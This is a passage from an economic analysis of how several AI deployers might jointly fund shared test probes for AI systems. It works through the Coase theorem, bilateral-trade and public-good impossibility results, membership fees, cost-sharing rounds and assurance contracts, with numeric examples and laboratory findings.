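The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain and enforce agreements without cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that truly voluntary bargaining includes the choice not to take part. In their model, outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs can undo the efficient equilibrium. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, summarises their results as showing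 that when people choose at random whether to join, larger groups are less likely to reach an efficient outcome. A probe pool would have more than trivial transaction costs, because its members' lawyers would have to agree on confidentiality and liability.

Dixit and Olson also outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency. For deployers, this would most obviously be a regulator that makes membership compulsory. Denying outsiders the probes would also reduce the gain from leaving, though Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) show in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* that some parties may still gain by staying out and negotiating access later.

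### Experiments on joining

People join more often in experiments than these models predict. Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory and found that outcomes were inefficient, but less so than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups. In *Non-Excludable Public Good Experiments*, Saijo, Yamato and Yokotani (2003) ran a two-player game in which players could first commit to contributing nothing. Fewer did so as the experiment went on.

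One reason may be spite. *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good* (Cason, Saijo and Yamato, 1999) compared players in the United States and Japan. The Japanese players were more likely to act spitefully in the early rounds, even though they never met the same opponent twice, and later contributed more efficiently than the Americans. A player who expects to be punished for staying out has a reason to join, even if the other player has to give something up to punish them.

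Members of a probe pool could in principle do the same. If one of the ten deployers left and the other nine responded by buying only 230 probes, the one that left would net $450,000, down from $472,000 as a member. But buying so few would cost each of the nine about $32,000. Their managers would find that hard to justify, so a member thinking of leaving might not believe the threat.

### What changes when several deployers buy together

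A single deployer can refuse any price above what the probes are worth to it, so it never has to cover a shortfall. A pool has to collect the authors' price, including information rents, from members who also have private information and may be better off outside the pool.

A pool also has more to keep secret. A deployer that buys alone doesn't have to tell anyone how much a fault would cost it, but a pool member has to tell at least the host. Rivals could use the figure to see where the member is vulnerable, and a provider could use it to see how much the member depends on its system. To estimate the figure well, the member would want to read the probes first, which creates another chance for them to leak.

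Leaks also change what a member should pay. In the version of the pivotal mechanism in which nobody loses, the clinic uses the set for free because its use doesn't harm the others. Suppose, though, that each member has a 5% chance of leaking the set, and that a leak makes it worthless to everyone. Admitting the clinic then costs the bank and the law firm about $4,700 in expected value. If the pool charged members for this harm, the clinic would pay that amount and still gain about $8,100 by joining. A deployer that valued the set at less than about $5,500 would lose by paying the charge, and the pool would be better off without that deployer.

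## What the bilateral-trade and public-good impossibility theorems imply

The pivotal and expected-externality mechanisms make some members worse off unless outsiders contribute money. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that often no efficient mechanism can avoid this problem, even with two parties. Later theorems extended the result to public goods, where the problem can get much worse as the group grows.

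### One seller and one buyer

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer may want. Giving it up costs the seller c, and having it is worth v to the buyer. The theorem has four conditions:

- Each party knows only its own amount, and the two amounts are independent.
- Each amount can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
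- Both parties are risk neutral, and a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they trade.
- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no incentive-compatible mechanism with voluntary participation makes the parties trade exactly when v is greater than c. The result covers every form of bargaining, because every equilibrium of a bargaining game has an equivalent mechanism in which both parties report truthfully.

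Suppose that c and v are each equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100,000, and count in units of $100,000. Because a buyer could understate its value, honesty is worthwhile only if the buyer's expected gain rises with v at a rate equal to its chance of getting the object. If trade is efficient, that chance is v, the probability that the seller's cost c is below v. A buyer with value v must therefore expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6, or about $16,667 per negotiation.

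For other distributions, the smallest sufficient subsidy is

∫ (1 − F_B(t)) F_S(t) dt,

where F_B(t) and F_S(t) are the probabilities that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are at most t. The integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost.

Without a subsidy, the parties have to forgo some worthwhile trades. The buyer's *virtual value* is its value less the amount the mechanism must leave it to induce truthful reporting. In the uniform example this is 2v − 1, and the seller's virtual cost is 2c. Across completed trades, the average virtual value must be at least the average virtual cost, so v must exceed c by at least 1/2 on average. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gap would be only 1/3. The best mechanism reaches 1/2 by allowing trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

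Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple game with this outcome. Both parties name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a buyer with a value of $60,000 offers about $48,300, and a seller with a cost of $40,000 asks for about $51,700. They don't trade, so they lose a joint gain of $20,000.

The table compares four rules for the uniform example. The averages include negotiations that end without a trade.

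| Rule | Chance of trade | Average total gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy | 50% | $16,667 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | 28% | $14,063 | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50,000 | 25% | $12,500 | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | 12.5% | $8,333 | 50% |

A fixed price does nearly as well as the best possible rule and can be set without knowing the distributions. A profit-seeking broker does much worse, because it allows trade only when v exceeds c by at least $50,000 and keeps half of the gain from those trades. A pool's host that charged as much as it could for arranging exchanges would have the same incentive to restrict them.

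The rule that requires a gap of 1/4 maximises the two parties' total gain. A designer who cares more about one side than the other, perhaps because small deployers are mostly buyers, may need a different rule. Yang and Yang show that one family of rules is enough for any weighting of the two sides. Under these rules, the parties trade when the buyer's value exceeds a marked-up version of the seller's cost. If the cost falls within a certain interval, the mechanism first replaces it with one of the interval's two endpoints, drawn at random.

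### What a deployer gives up when it sells its probes

A deployer that sells a copy of its probe set keeps its own, but it gives up some secrecy and perhaps a competitive advantage. If the set saves the seller $450,000 a year and the buyer has a 5% chance of leaking it, the expected cost of exposure to the seller is $22,500. Both sides can roughly estimate that cost, but the buyer will find it harder to judge any competitive advantage the seller loses, because that depends on how the two compete.

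A law firm that sells a probe to a hospital does not lose a competitive advantage. If the firm's cost is certainly below $40,000 and the probe is certainly worth more than that to the hospital, they can always trade at $40,000. The bilateral-trade impossibility theorem does not apply because the ranges of possible costs and values do not overlap.

Even when the seller's possible costs overlap with the buyer's possible values, the loss of efficiency can be small. Suppose the seller's cost lies anywhere from zero to $40,000 and the buyer's value anywhere from $20,000 to $120,000, with all amounts equally likely. Full efficiency would require a subsidy of about $13,300, but a fixed price of $40,000 still achieves 95% of the possible gains from trade. The bilateral-trade theorem therefore matters most for sales between close competitors, where the seller may lose as much as the buyer gains.

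The condition on densities also matters. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either $10,000 or $40,000 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $30,000. A price of $20,000 is then fully efficient. If every amount in between is also possible, however unlikely, no mechanism is fully efficient, although a price of $20,000 is still nearly efficient when those amounts are unlikely enough.

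Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a dollar is always worth the same to a party. They find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information. Their result could apply to a start-up that is short of cash. The original assumption is reasonable for large companies that spend a small part of their budgets on probes.

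### Two deployers that fund one set

Two deployers that want to buy a new set together face the same problem as the buyer and seller. Suppose the set costs $100,000, and each deployer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. They should buy it when their values add up to at least $100,000.

Define c as 1 − v₁, the part of the cost that the first deployer's value does not cover. The deployers should then buy when v₂ is at least c. If the second deployer pays p and the first pays the remaining 1 − p, the first gains

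v₁ − (1 − p) = p − c,

which is exactly what a seller with cost c gains from a price of p. Every figure in the table therefore carries over. The best voluntary arrangement buys the set only when the two values add up to at least $125,000. Two deployers that each value it at $60,000 would go without a set that is worth $20,000 more to them than it costs. An equal split, with a veto for each deployer, corresponds to the fixed price and achieves 75% of the possible gains.

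Güth and Hellwig (1986), in *The Private Supply of a Public Good*, studied a public good sold by a profit-maximising monopolist. As Hellwig (2021) notes in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, their results include the corresponding impossibility theorem for groups of any size with independent private values. If members' values can be as low as zero and the good is sometimes but not always worth its cost, no mechanism combines efficiency, truthful reporting, voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

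Here too, there are exceptions when only a few values are possible. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, gives an example with two people who each value the good at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Suppose that two deployers each value a set of probes at either nothing or $100,000. If a deployer with the high value claims the low one, the chance that the pool buys the set falls from certainty to one half, so the deployer will pay up to $50,000 to keep the purchase certain. Each deployer has the high value half the time, so together they pay up to $50,000 on average. The pool buys whenever at least one deployer has the high value, which is three-quarters of the time, so it can afford a set costing up to about $66,700. Full efficiency is impossible if the set costs between that and $100,000.

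### Why large pools can collect so little

With many members, virtual values show the limit on payments most easily. Members' expected payments cannot exceed their expected virtual values, counting only the cases where the pool buys. A member's virtual value, averaged over all its possible reports, equals the lowest value it could have. A pool that always buys can therefore charge each member no more than that member would pay if its value were the lowest possible.

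Suppose 100 deployers have independent values for a set of probes, each uniformly distributed between zero and $100,000. The set costs $2 million, and the pool cannot exclude anyone. The deployers' values add up to about $5 million, so buying is almost always efficient. In units of $100,000, the total virtual value is 2S − 100, where S is the sum of the values. To cover the cost, it must average at least 20 when the pool buys, so S must average at least 60. But S has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2.9. The best the pool can do is buy only when S is above about 59, which happens about 0.07% of the time.

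The table shows the highest possible chance of buying for pools of different sizes. In one column the cost grows with membership, and in the other it is fixed. The figures for ten or more deployers use the normal approximation.

| Deployers | Set costs $20,000 per deployer | Set costs $100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 28% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 15% | 78% |
| 50 | 2% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 91% |

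With two deployers, buying is efficient 92% of the time at the lower cost and 50% of the time at the higher one. With ten or more, it is almost always efficient at either cost.

Economists reached this result in several ways. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied compensation for people harmed by pollution, who can exaggerate the harm much as deployers can understate how much they value the probes. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's consent. They proved that under mild conditions, with independent private information, the chance of an efficient agreement falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that agreement is efficient. So even if deployers all know that a set of probes is worth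 its total cost, they still need a way to divide the cost that none of them would refuse.

This happens because most members of a large group have little influence on whether it buys. Neeman measures a member's influence as the variance in the chance of buying that is due to that member's report. For independent members, these variances add up to at most 1, however many members there are. In a pool of 100, most members can therefore claim to have no use for the set and hardly change the outcome, so they will not pay much towards it.

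Participation is even harder to secure in the pool than these theorems assume. Neeman counts participation as voluntary if members do at least as well as they would without the good. But in the earlier game about joining, a deployer that stayed out could still benefit from what the others bought.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, cite oil fields as a real example. Landowners above the same reservoir generally agree that managing it as a single unit is more efficient than drilling separately. Yet in 1975, more than a century after oil was discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not completely unified. Case studies of property-rights reforms found that agreement was harder when there were more participants and when their gains and losses were more uncertain. This fits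 the theory, but large groups also have higher legal and negotiating costs, which could produce the same pattern.

Size has the opposite effect in markets for private goods. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) among many papers showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. One trader among thousands can hardly move the price, which is the only way it could gain from misreporting. A member of an equally large pool hardly affects the decision either, so it has little to lose by misreporting. The market for experts' working hours should therefore become more efficient as more deployers hire from it, even while a pool that funds a shared set gets harder to run.

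### Fixed costs and growing costs

The collapse in large groups depends on a cost that grows with membership. Neeman's theorem, for example, assumes that the good costs at least some fixed amount per member. A probe set, however, usually costs the same to write for ten deployers as for a hundred.

In *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, Hellwig (2003) analysed a public good whose costs do not depend on the number of participants. If the efficient amount of the good stays bounded as the group grows, the most that a voluntary mechanism can best provide approaches that efficient amount. If benefits and costs instead follow power laws, the best voluntary amount grows large but becomes small relative to the efficient one. Hellwig also found, in *The Impact of the Number of Participants*, that more participants are always beneficial when the benefit and cost functions are fixed.

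Neither of these cases exactly fits the earlier examples, where the efficient number of probes rises with the logarithm of the number of deployers, but we can still apply the method used for the table. Suppose the ten deployers' stakes are private and equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, which keeps the average at $500,000. The efficient set for that average has 461 probes and costs about $230,000. If the deployers had to buy the whole set or nothing, they could buy it up to 94% of the time. For 100 such deployers, the set has 691 probes and costs about $345,000, and the chance is about 97.5%. At these stakes, private information alone does little to prevent a pool, as long as deployers who refuse to take part don't get the probes.

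But leaks can make the cost grow with membership. In the earlier example, the club replaces its $115,000 set whenever it leaks, so at a 5% leak rate each member adds about $5,750 a year to the club's bill. If members' values for the set range from zero to $900,000, a pool of 100 could still buy it up to 94% of the time, but a pool of 10,000 only about a third of the time.

A pool's costs would also grow if it had to cover a different use of AI for each new member. It could avoid much of the problem by splitting its probes into a shared core and specialised parts, and charging members only for the parts they use. The theorem would then apply only to the core.

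### Members that are sure to value the set

If all 100 deployers in the pool valued the $2 million set at $20,000 or more, the pool could fund it by charging each of them $20,000, and none would refuse. If the lowest possible value were $10,000, the pool could buy the set about 7% of the time, compared with 0.07% when values can be zero.

Recruiting members with a clear need for the probes can therefore help more than recruiting many members. The lowest value a member might place on the probes is higher in a pool for banks that already use AI to approve loans than in one open to any company with a chatbot. But the pool needs evidence of that minimum, because every applicant has a reason to claim that it values the probes as little as a member possibly could.

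### Signing up before values are known

Voluntary participation is easier to achieve if deployers commit before they know their own values. Two deployers considering the $100,000 set could sign a contract to use the expected-externality mechanism. Each expects to gain about $8,300 at that point, so both are willing to sign. Once they learn their values, a deployer with no use for the set expects to lose about $8,300, and any deployer with a value below about $41,000 would prefer to leave. The contract works only if it stops them from leaving, for instance with an exit fee of about $8,300.

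The 100 deployers could use a simpler contract, in which they agree in advance to buy the $2 million set and pay $20,000 each, since they are almost certain that it is worth buying. Each expects to gain $30,000, although about a fifth of them will find that the set is worth less to them than their share.

In practice, deployers already know something about their stakes when a pool invites them. A clinic that has had an expensive failure is in a different position from one that has not yet bought an AI system. A long contract comes closer to the theoretical condition that deployers join before they know their stakes, because nobody knows what faults the models released three years from now will have. Letting deployers leave at the end of each year would remove most of that advantage.

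### Outside money and shared ownership

A subsidy removes the impossibility, but it can be poor value if the aim is only to increase the members' total gains. For the two deployers, a subsidy of $16,667 raises the total gain by about $2,600, from $14,063 to $16,667. The rest of the subsidy is a transfer to the deployers. A government or foundation might still consider the subsidy worthwhile if the tests also protect the public.

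With 100 deployers, an outsider would have to pay the whole $2 million to guarantee the purchase of the set, because every deployer might value it at zero. If the outsider paid $1.9 million on condition that the deployers covered the rest, the chance of buying the set would rise from 0.07% to 91%. The gift helps because a mechanism collects the remainder from the deployers, whereas under the purely voluntary payment discussed earlier, a small gift only replaced their own spending.

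*Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites McAfee's (1991) result that efficient trade can be possible if the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party absorbs surpluses and deficits. A host with financial reserves could take that role in some cases, but this would not solve the uniform example, where there is a deficit even on average.

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) showed that if partners own equal enough shares of an asset, an efficient mechanism can give it to whoever values it most without outside money. With two partners and uniformly distributed values, each share must be between about 21% and 79%. A partner with a mid-sized share does not know whether it will end up buying or selling, so it has less reason to overstate or understate its value.

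This could help two deployers that jointly own a secret set and want to give one of them sole control, but it does not help them pay for a set that nobody has written yet. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the one-asset models to two agents negotiating over two assets, which is closer to the case of deployers that might swap their sets.

### Bets on what other members report

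All the figures so far are based on the assumption that deployers' values are independent. If values are correlated, a pool could use the bets described in the last section, which Crémer and McLean showed can in theory leave members with no information rent.

In Neeman's example, each of two deployers values a set of probes at either nothing or $100,000, and each thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other values it the same. The pool makes each deployer accept a bet that wins $100,000 if the two reports match and loses $200,000 if they don't. An honest deployer breaks even on average, while a dishonest one expects to lose $100,000. No deployer can save more than that by understating its value, so the pool can charge each one the full amount the set is worth to it.

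The bets must be larger when the correlation is weaker. If the chance of having the same value is 51% instead of 67%, each deployer must be ready to win or lose about $2.5 million to create the same incentive, and few deployers would accept that risk. The deployers could also collude, since if both have the high value and agree to claim the low one, each wins its bet. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) found that a mechanism that can pay participants but never charge them faces a constraint similar to the one for independent values.

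Neeman's more basic objection is that the bets reveal a deployer's beliefs about others, which reveal its own value only if each belief goes with a single value. A bank might expect other banks to value a set highly because it has read about their failures, yet have no use for the set because its own employees check every answer. That bank would choose the same bet as one with a high value. Once deployers with the same beliefs can have different values, some information rent remains, and the chance of providing a good whose cost grows with membership again falls to zero in large groups.

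That theorem describes a limit, and convergence to it may be slow. Neeman derives a rate proportional to n^(−1/12), so halving it would take about 4,000 times as many members. The theorem alone therefore gives little guidance about the size of the problem for a pool of 20 or 50 deployers with correlated values.

Bets also require the designer to know what members believe about one another, which Hellwig calls highly implausible in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, considers a designer who instead gives priority to the cases with the worst outcomes. This leads to efficient mechanisms for auctions and for selling to a single buyer, but not for a firm that supplies a public good for profit. If the cost per member stays constant as the group grows, the firm has an appreciable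 chance of supplying the good only when nearly everyone values it highly.

### When the same fault threatens every deployer

The private-value theorems assume that each deployer knows what a probe set is worth to it, and that learning what other deployers know would not change that value. This assumption often fails when deployers use the same model. If one bank has seen the model misread contracts, its evidence affects how much every other deployer should pay for a test. Economists call values that depend on others' information *interdependent*.

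Interdependence can make joint funding easier. Suppose ten deployers would all lose the same amount from a fault but have different evidence about how likely it is. If they split the cost of a probe equally, they all want to buy it in the same circumstances, so none of them gains by hiding or exaggerating its evidence. The budget balances, and nobody expects to lose by taking part. The same holds if their losses differ in known proportions and each pays in proportion to its loss. A pool could approximate this by charging members according to their use of the AI system, as long as that is a fair guide to their losses.

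The impossibility result applies again when members also have private reasons to care more or less than their usage suggests. The pivotal mechanism also becomes somewhat less appealing, because a member's evidence now affects the other members' benefits and, through them, its own extra payment.

Lehrer and Neeman prove that large groups fail even with interdependent preferences, if the mechanism treats members anonymously and some would lose from the proposed change. They assume that people may know a lot about their neighbours but learn almost nothing from this about the group as a whole. This assumption excludes a hidden condition that affects everyone at once, such as an undiscovered fault in a model they all use, so the theorem does not cover the case that matters most for probes.

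Hellwig's 2021 model includes such a common shock, although each member still knows its own value. The shock makes members' reports more useful. When values are independent, a large pool can predict the average value and decide without asking anyone, but with a common shock it has to find out whether the set is worth buying that year. Hellwig shows that if membership is compulsory, a very large group can learn this at almost no cost while sharing the bill equally. If members can refuse after learning their values, the natural extension of the expected-externality mechanism again leaves some of them worse off. Bets could correct this for many versions of the model and balance the budget on average, but whether they could balance it in every case is an open question.

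Interdependence can also prevent the sale of an existing set of probes, because the seller knows more about its quality. Suppose a set is worth the same amount to both deployers, but only the seller knows that amount, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. Selling to a close competitor costs the seller 70% of the set's value. At a price of $35,000, the seller would sell only sets worth less than $50,000, which are worth $25,000 to the buyer on average. The buyer should therefore refuse, and the same is true at every other price, even though the deployers could both gain from trading any set that has some value. Economists call this the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars.

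If the seller loses 30% of a set's worth by selling it, the two sides can trade at $30,000. The seller will accept that price for any set, and the buyer will pay it because the average set is worth $50,000 to them. In this example, trade breaks down once the seller's loss exceeds half of the set's worth. A seller that risks only a 5% chance of a leak is far below that level, but one that would lose most of its lead over a rival may not be.

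## Fees, exclusion and conditional pledges

If 100 deployers have independent values between zero and $100,000 for a $2 million probe set, a pool that cannot exclude anyone will almost never be able to buy it. A pool that can refuse access to deployers that don't pay can simply charge a membership fee.

### What a fee can raise

In units of $100,000, the deployers' values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the set costs 20. A deployer joins if its value is at least the fee p, so the fee raises 100p(1 − p) on average. The lowest fee that covers the cost is 0.276, or about $27,600. About 72 deployers join at that fee. The other 28 value the set at $13,800 on average, and giving them access would cost almost nothing. Excluding them loses about $382,000 of the $3 million surplus the deployers would have if they all had access, so the pool keeps 87% of that surplus.

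*Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2004) showed that in a large group, a fixed fee does almost as well as the best voluntary mechanism. One deployer among many hardly affects whether the pool buys the probes, so it will pay only for access. The pool therefore cannot collect much more from a deployer that values the probes highly than from one that is barely willing to join.

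The table compares three fees for the 100 deployers, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Fee | Members | Revenue | Total surplus | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with outside funding | 100 | 0 | 3,000 | 100% |
| 27.6, covers the cost | 72 | 2,000 | 2,618 | 87% |
| 50, highest profit | 50 | 2,500 | 1,750 | 58% |

Norman's 2002 draft compares a host that covers its costs with one that maximises its profit. In a large group, both buy an all-or-nothing set of probes in nearly the same circumstances, but the profit-seeking host charges more and excludes more deployers. If the size of the set can vary, the profit-seeking host generally also buys too small a set.

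These figures are averages. The number of deployers that join at $27,600 varies, and about half the time it would be too low to cover the cost. At $34,500, the pool needs only 58 members and gets them about 95% of the time. It then keeps just over three-quarters of the ideal surplus on average.

The set is worth about $5 million to the deployers, but no fee raises more than $2.5 million on average. So no fee can pay for a $3 million set, even though it is worth buying. Norman proved that if the cost exceeds what the best fee can raise, the chance that the deployers buy the set under any voluntary mechanism, however complicated, falls to zero as the group grows. If the cost is below that level, the chance under the best mechanism rises to one.

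Norman's result applies when costs grow with the size of the group. In Hellwig's model, where the cost is fixed, exclusion can become unnecessary because each person pays so little. The 100 deployers could cover a $100,000 set with a fee of about $1,000, and on average only one of them would decline.

### Different fees and bundles

A pool can often raise more by charging different fees to different kinds of deployer. Suppose 50 deployers are banks with values between zero and $150,000, and 50 are clinics with values between zero and $50,000. A single fee raises at most $1.875 million, less than the set's $2 million cost. If the pool knows only which deployers are banks, it can still cover the cost by charging banks about $41,500 and clinics about $13,800, and 72% of each group joins.

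Selling several sets together can also help. In *Optimal Provision of Multiple Excludable Public Goods*, Fang and Norman (2008) studied a class of cases where each person's value for each good is either high or low. They found that bundling can raise the chance of supplying a worthwhile good in a large group from zero to one, and that it excludes fewer people.

Uniformly distributed values give a similar result. Suppose two sets cost $2.6 million each, and each deployer's values for them are independent. No fee for a single set can cover its cost, but a fee of about $67,000 for both covers the full cost, and 77% of the deployers join. This works because a deployer with little use for one set often has more use for the other, so values for the bundle vary less relative to their average. If the same deployers valued both sets highly, bundling would gain nothing.

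### Dividing the cost in rounds

Moulin and Shenker (2001), in *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, analysed a procedure that sets the fee from the deployers' reports. The pool first offers every deployer an equal share of the cost. Those that value the set at less than their share drop out, and the pool divides the cost equally among the rest. The pool repeats this until everyone left accepts or nobody is left. Because the share adjusts to demand, the 100 deployers would buy the $2 million set more than 98% of the time.

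The procedure can fail badly in small groups. In the earlier example, a $90,000 set is worth $70,000 to a bank, $35,000 to a law firm and $15,000 to a clinic. In the first round each share is $30,000, and the clinic drops out. The share rises to $45,000, and the law firm drops out. The bank would then have to pay the whole $90,000, so it drops out too, and nobody buys the set even though it is worth $120,000 to the three of them combined.

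In return, the payments always equal the cost, and no truthful member pays more than the set is worth to it. No member can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, because its report only determines when it drops out. Groups cannot gain by coordinating false reports either, unless they pay one another. If the law firm pretended to value the set at $45,000, the bank would gain $25,000 but the law firm would lose $10,000, so it would want compensation.

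A deployer might also sign up under two names. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) studies this deception, called a *Sybil* strategy. If the bank did this, there would be four shares of $22,500, and the clinic would drop out. The other three shares would rise to $30,000 each, which the law firm would accept. The bank would pay $60,000 for its two shares and gain $10,000. The trick helps both the bank and the law firm here, so reporting honestly under one name is no longer always the bank's best choice. But the bank has to guess the law firm's value to know whether the trick will work.

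The shares do not have to be equal. Moulin and Shenker's 1996 draft shows that the same guarantees hold for any formula under which a member's share never rises when others join. If the pool knew that the bank used the AI system four times as much as the clinic, and the law firm twice as much as the clinic, it could divide the cost in those proportions. The bank would pay about $51,400, the law firm $25,700 and the clinic $12,900, and all three would accept. But if usage were a poor guide to value, such a formula could do worse than equal shares. Equal shares have the smallest worst-case loss of all these formulas when everyone uses the same set of probes.

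### How bad the worst case is

The worst case for equal shares occurs when the members' values are just below the whole cost, half the cost, a third of it and so on. One member then drops out in every round until nobody is left. The lost surplus is almost

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) × cost,

or (Hₙ − 1) times the cost, where Hₙ is the sum of 1/k for k from 1 to n. This grows roughly with the logarithm of n. It comes to 1.9 times the cost for ten members and 4.2 times for a hundred.

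*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Dobzinski, Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan that, under some mild further conditions, no truthful mechanism can improve on this bound. *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017) similarly reports a loss of order log n for any truthful mechanism that always covers its cost.

Without exclusion, the worst case is far worse. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism* adds the cost of the set to the value lost by everyone who goes without it, then divides this total by the lowest possible total. If a truthful mechanism never runs a deficit and has to serve everyone or no one, the worst-case ratio is at least n − 1 + 1/n, which is about 99 for 100 members. With equal shares and exclusion, the ratio for 100 members is at most about 5.2.

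A pool has to accept a deficit to be fully efficient. Moulin and Shenker prove that only one truthful mechanism is efficient and voluntary and never pays anyone to take part. For the bank, the law firm and the clinic, this is the version of the pivotal mechanism in which nobody loses, and it leaves a deficit of $45,000. Equal shares avoid that deficit but give up a surplus of $30,000. In other cases the deficit can be smaller than the lost surplus.

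### Bidding with credits

After a pool collects its fees, it still has to decide repeatedly which tests to run. Onyeze and colleagues propose giving each participant a budget of artificial credits, in proportion to an agreed share, to spend over many rounds. In each round, a mechanism such as Moulin and Shenker's determines what to supply, who gets access and how many credits each participant pays. A small clinic could save its credits for the few tests that matter to it.

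Onyeze and colleagues study an equilibrium in which participants scale their bids so that their credits last until the end. In this equilibrium, no group could make all its members much better off by taking its share of the resources and deciding alone. This guarantee weakens as the number of participants grows, by the same Hₙ − 1.

The model allows participants' values to be correlated within a round, as they would be when a new version of an AI system worries every deployer at once. But it assumes that values are independent from one round to the next, which would not hold for a bank that worries about the same fault for months.

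### Pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

Some probe sets are useless below a minimum size. In the earlier example of the altered Devstral copy, a $1,600 set would save each of two deployers $1,375, but neither would pay for half of it without trusting the other to pay for the rest. In an *assurance contract*, pledges bind only if they add up to the target, so a deployer can pledge $800 without risking having to pay for an incomplete set.

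However, both could still pledge nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, proved that such failures disappear if people know one another's values and never make a pledge when another pledge would always do as well or better. A deployer should never pledge more than $1,375. Each therefore knows that the other will leave at least $225 unpaid, so a pledge below $225 can never get the set bought. Once both pledge more than $225, either can complete the purchase for less than $1,375, so failure is no longer an equilibrium.

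Tabarrok (1998) points out in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because someone who expects the others to refuse has no reason to agree. When 25 people all have to agree, there are more than 33 million equilibria, and only one provides the good.

Pledges also work less well when the set can have several sizes. Suppose that a core set costs $100,000 and is worth $100,000 to each of two deployers, and that an extension costs another $130,000 and is worth $70,000 to each. They should buy both. But if their pledges add up to $230,000, one of them has pledged at least $115,000. That deployer could cut its pledge by $100,000 and lose only the extension, which it values at $70,000. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting pledges for the core first and then holding a separate round for the extension.

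A host could instead announce that it will buy the full set of probes or nothing. But that threat is hard to believe if, as in the earlier game about joining, the remaining members would still want a slightly smaller set after one member refused.

### Paying pledgers when the target is missed

If the project fails, Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* also pays those who agreed to contribute. Suppose the host of the Devstral pool offers to charge each deployer $800 if both accept, and to pay $50 to a deployer that accepts alone. A deployer that accepts gains $575 if the other accepts and $50 if the other refuses. Refusing brings nothing in either case, so both accept and the host never pays the $50.

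If the contract can take effect when only some deployers accept, the others can still free ride. Excluding deployers that refuse prevents this, and accepting is then the best choice whatever the target.

The contract does less well when people's values are private. If values are uniformly distributed, the version that maximises the host's profit succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to make. In a large group, the promised payment would also have to be about as large as the price. The contract is more likely to succeed when people's values are close together.

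Tabarrok says the profit in this case is proportional to the number of people, but *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that it grows only with the square root of that number. Tabarrok's own formula supports the post. For 100 deployers who each value the set at up to $100,000, the formula gives a profit of about $199,000 before the cost of the set, and for 400 deployers it gives only twice as much. A fee with exclusion could raise $2.5 million from the same 100 deployers. So without exclusion, these contracts could fund a set that costs $100,000, but not one that costs $2 million.

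### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) studied a version in which the bonus is proportional to the pledge. In theory, if the possible bonuses do not exceed the net value of the good, the campaign always succeeds and nobody collects a bonus. In their experiment, people responded to bonuses as predicted, but with systematic deviations.

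*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested the idea with groups of ten students. Each student privately valued a project at between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. The group had two minutes to pledge the 300 needed to fund it, and every project was worth funding.

| Refund if the campaign failed | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
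|---|---|---|
| Pledges only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Pledges plus a 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 |
| Pledges plus a 20% bonus on those from the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Limiting the bonus to early pledges reduced what the sponsor would owe after a failed campaign from about 54 to about 40, based on the average pledges in failed campaigns.

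Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly tended to collapse. With the general bonus, many people waited until the last seconds to see whether others would reach the target, and some campaigns narrowly missed it. Bonuses remove the equilibria in which hardly anyone pledges, but people still have to settle who pays how much. The success rate fell over successive rounds in all three treatments.

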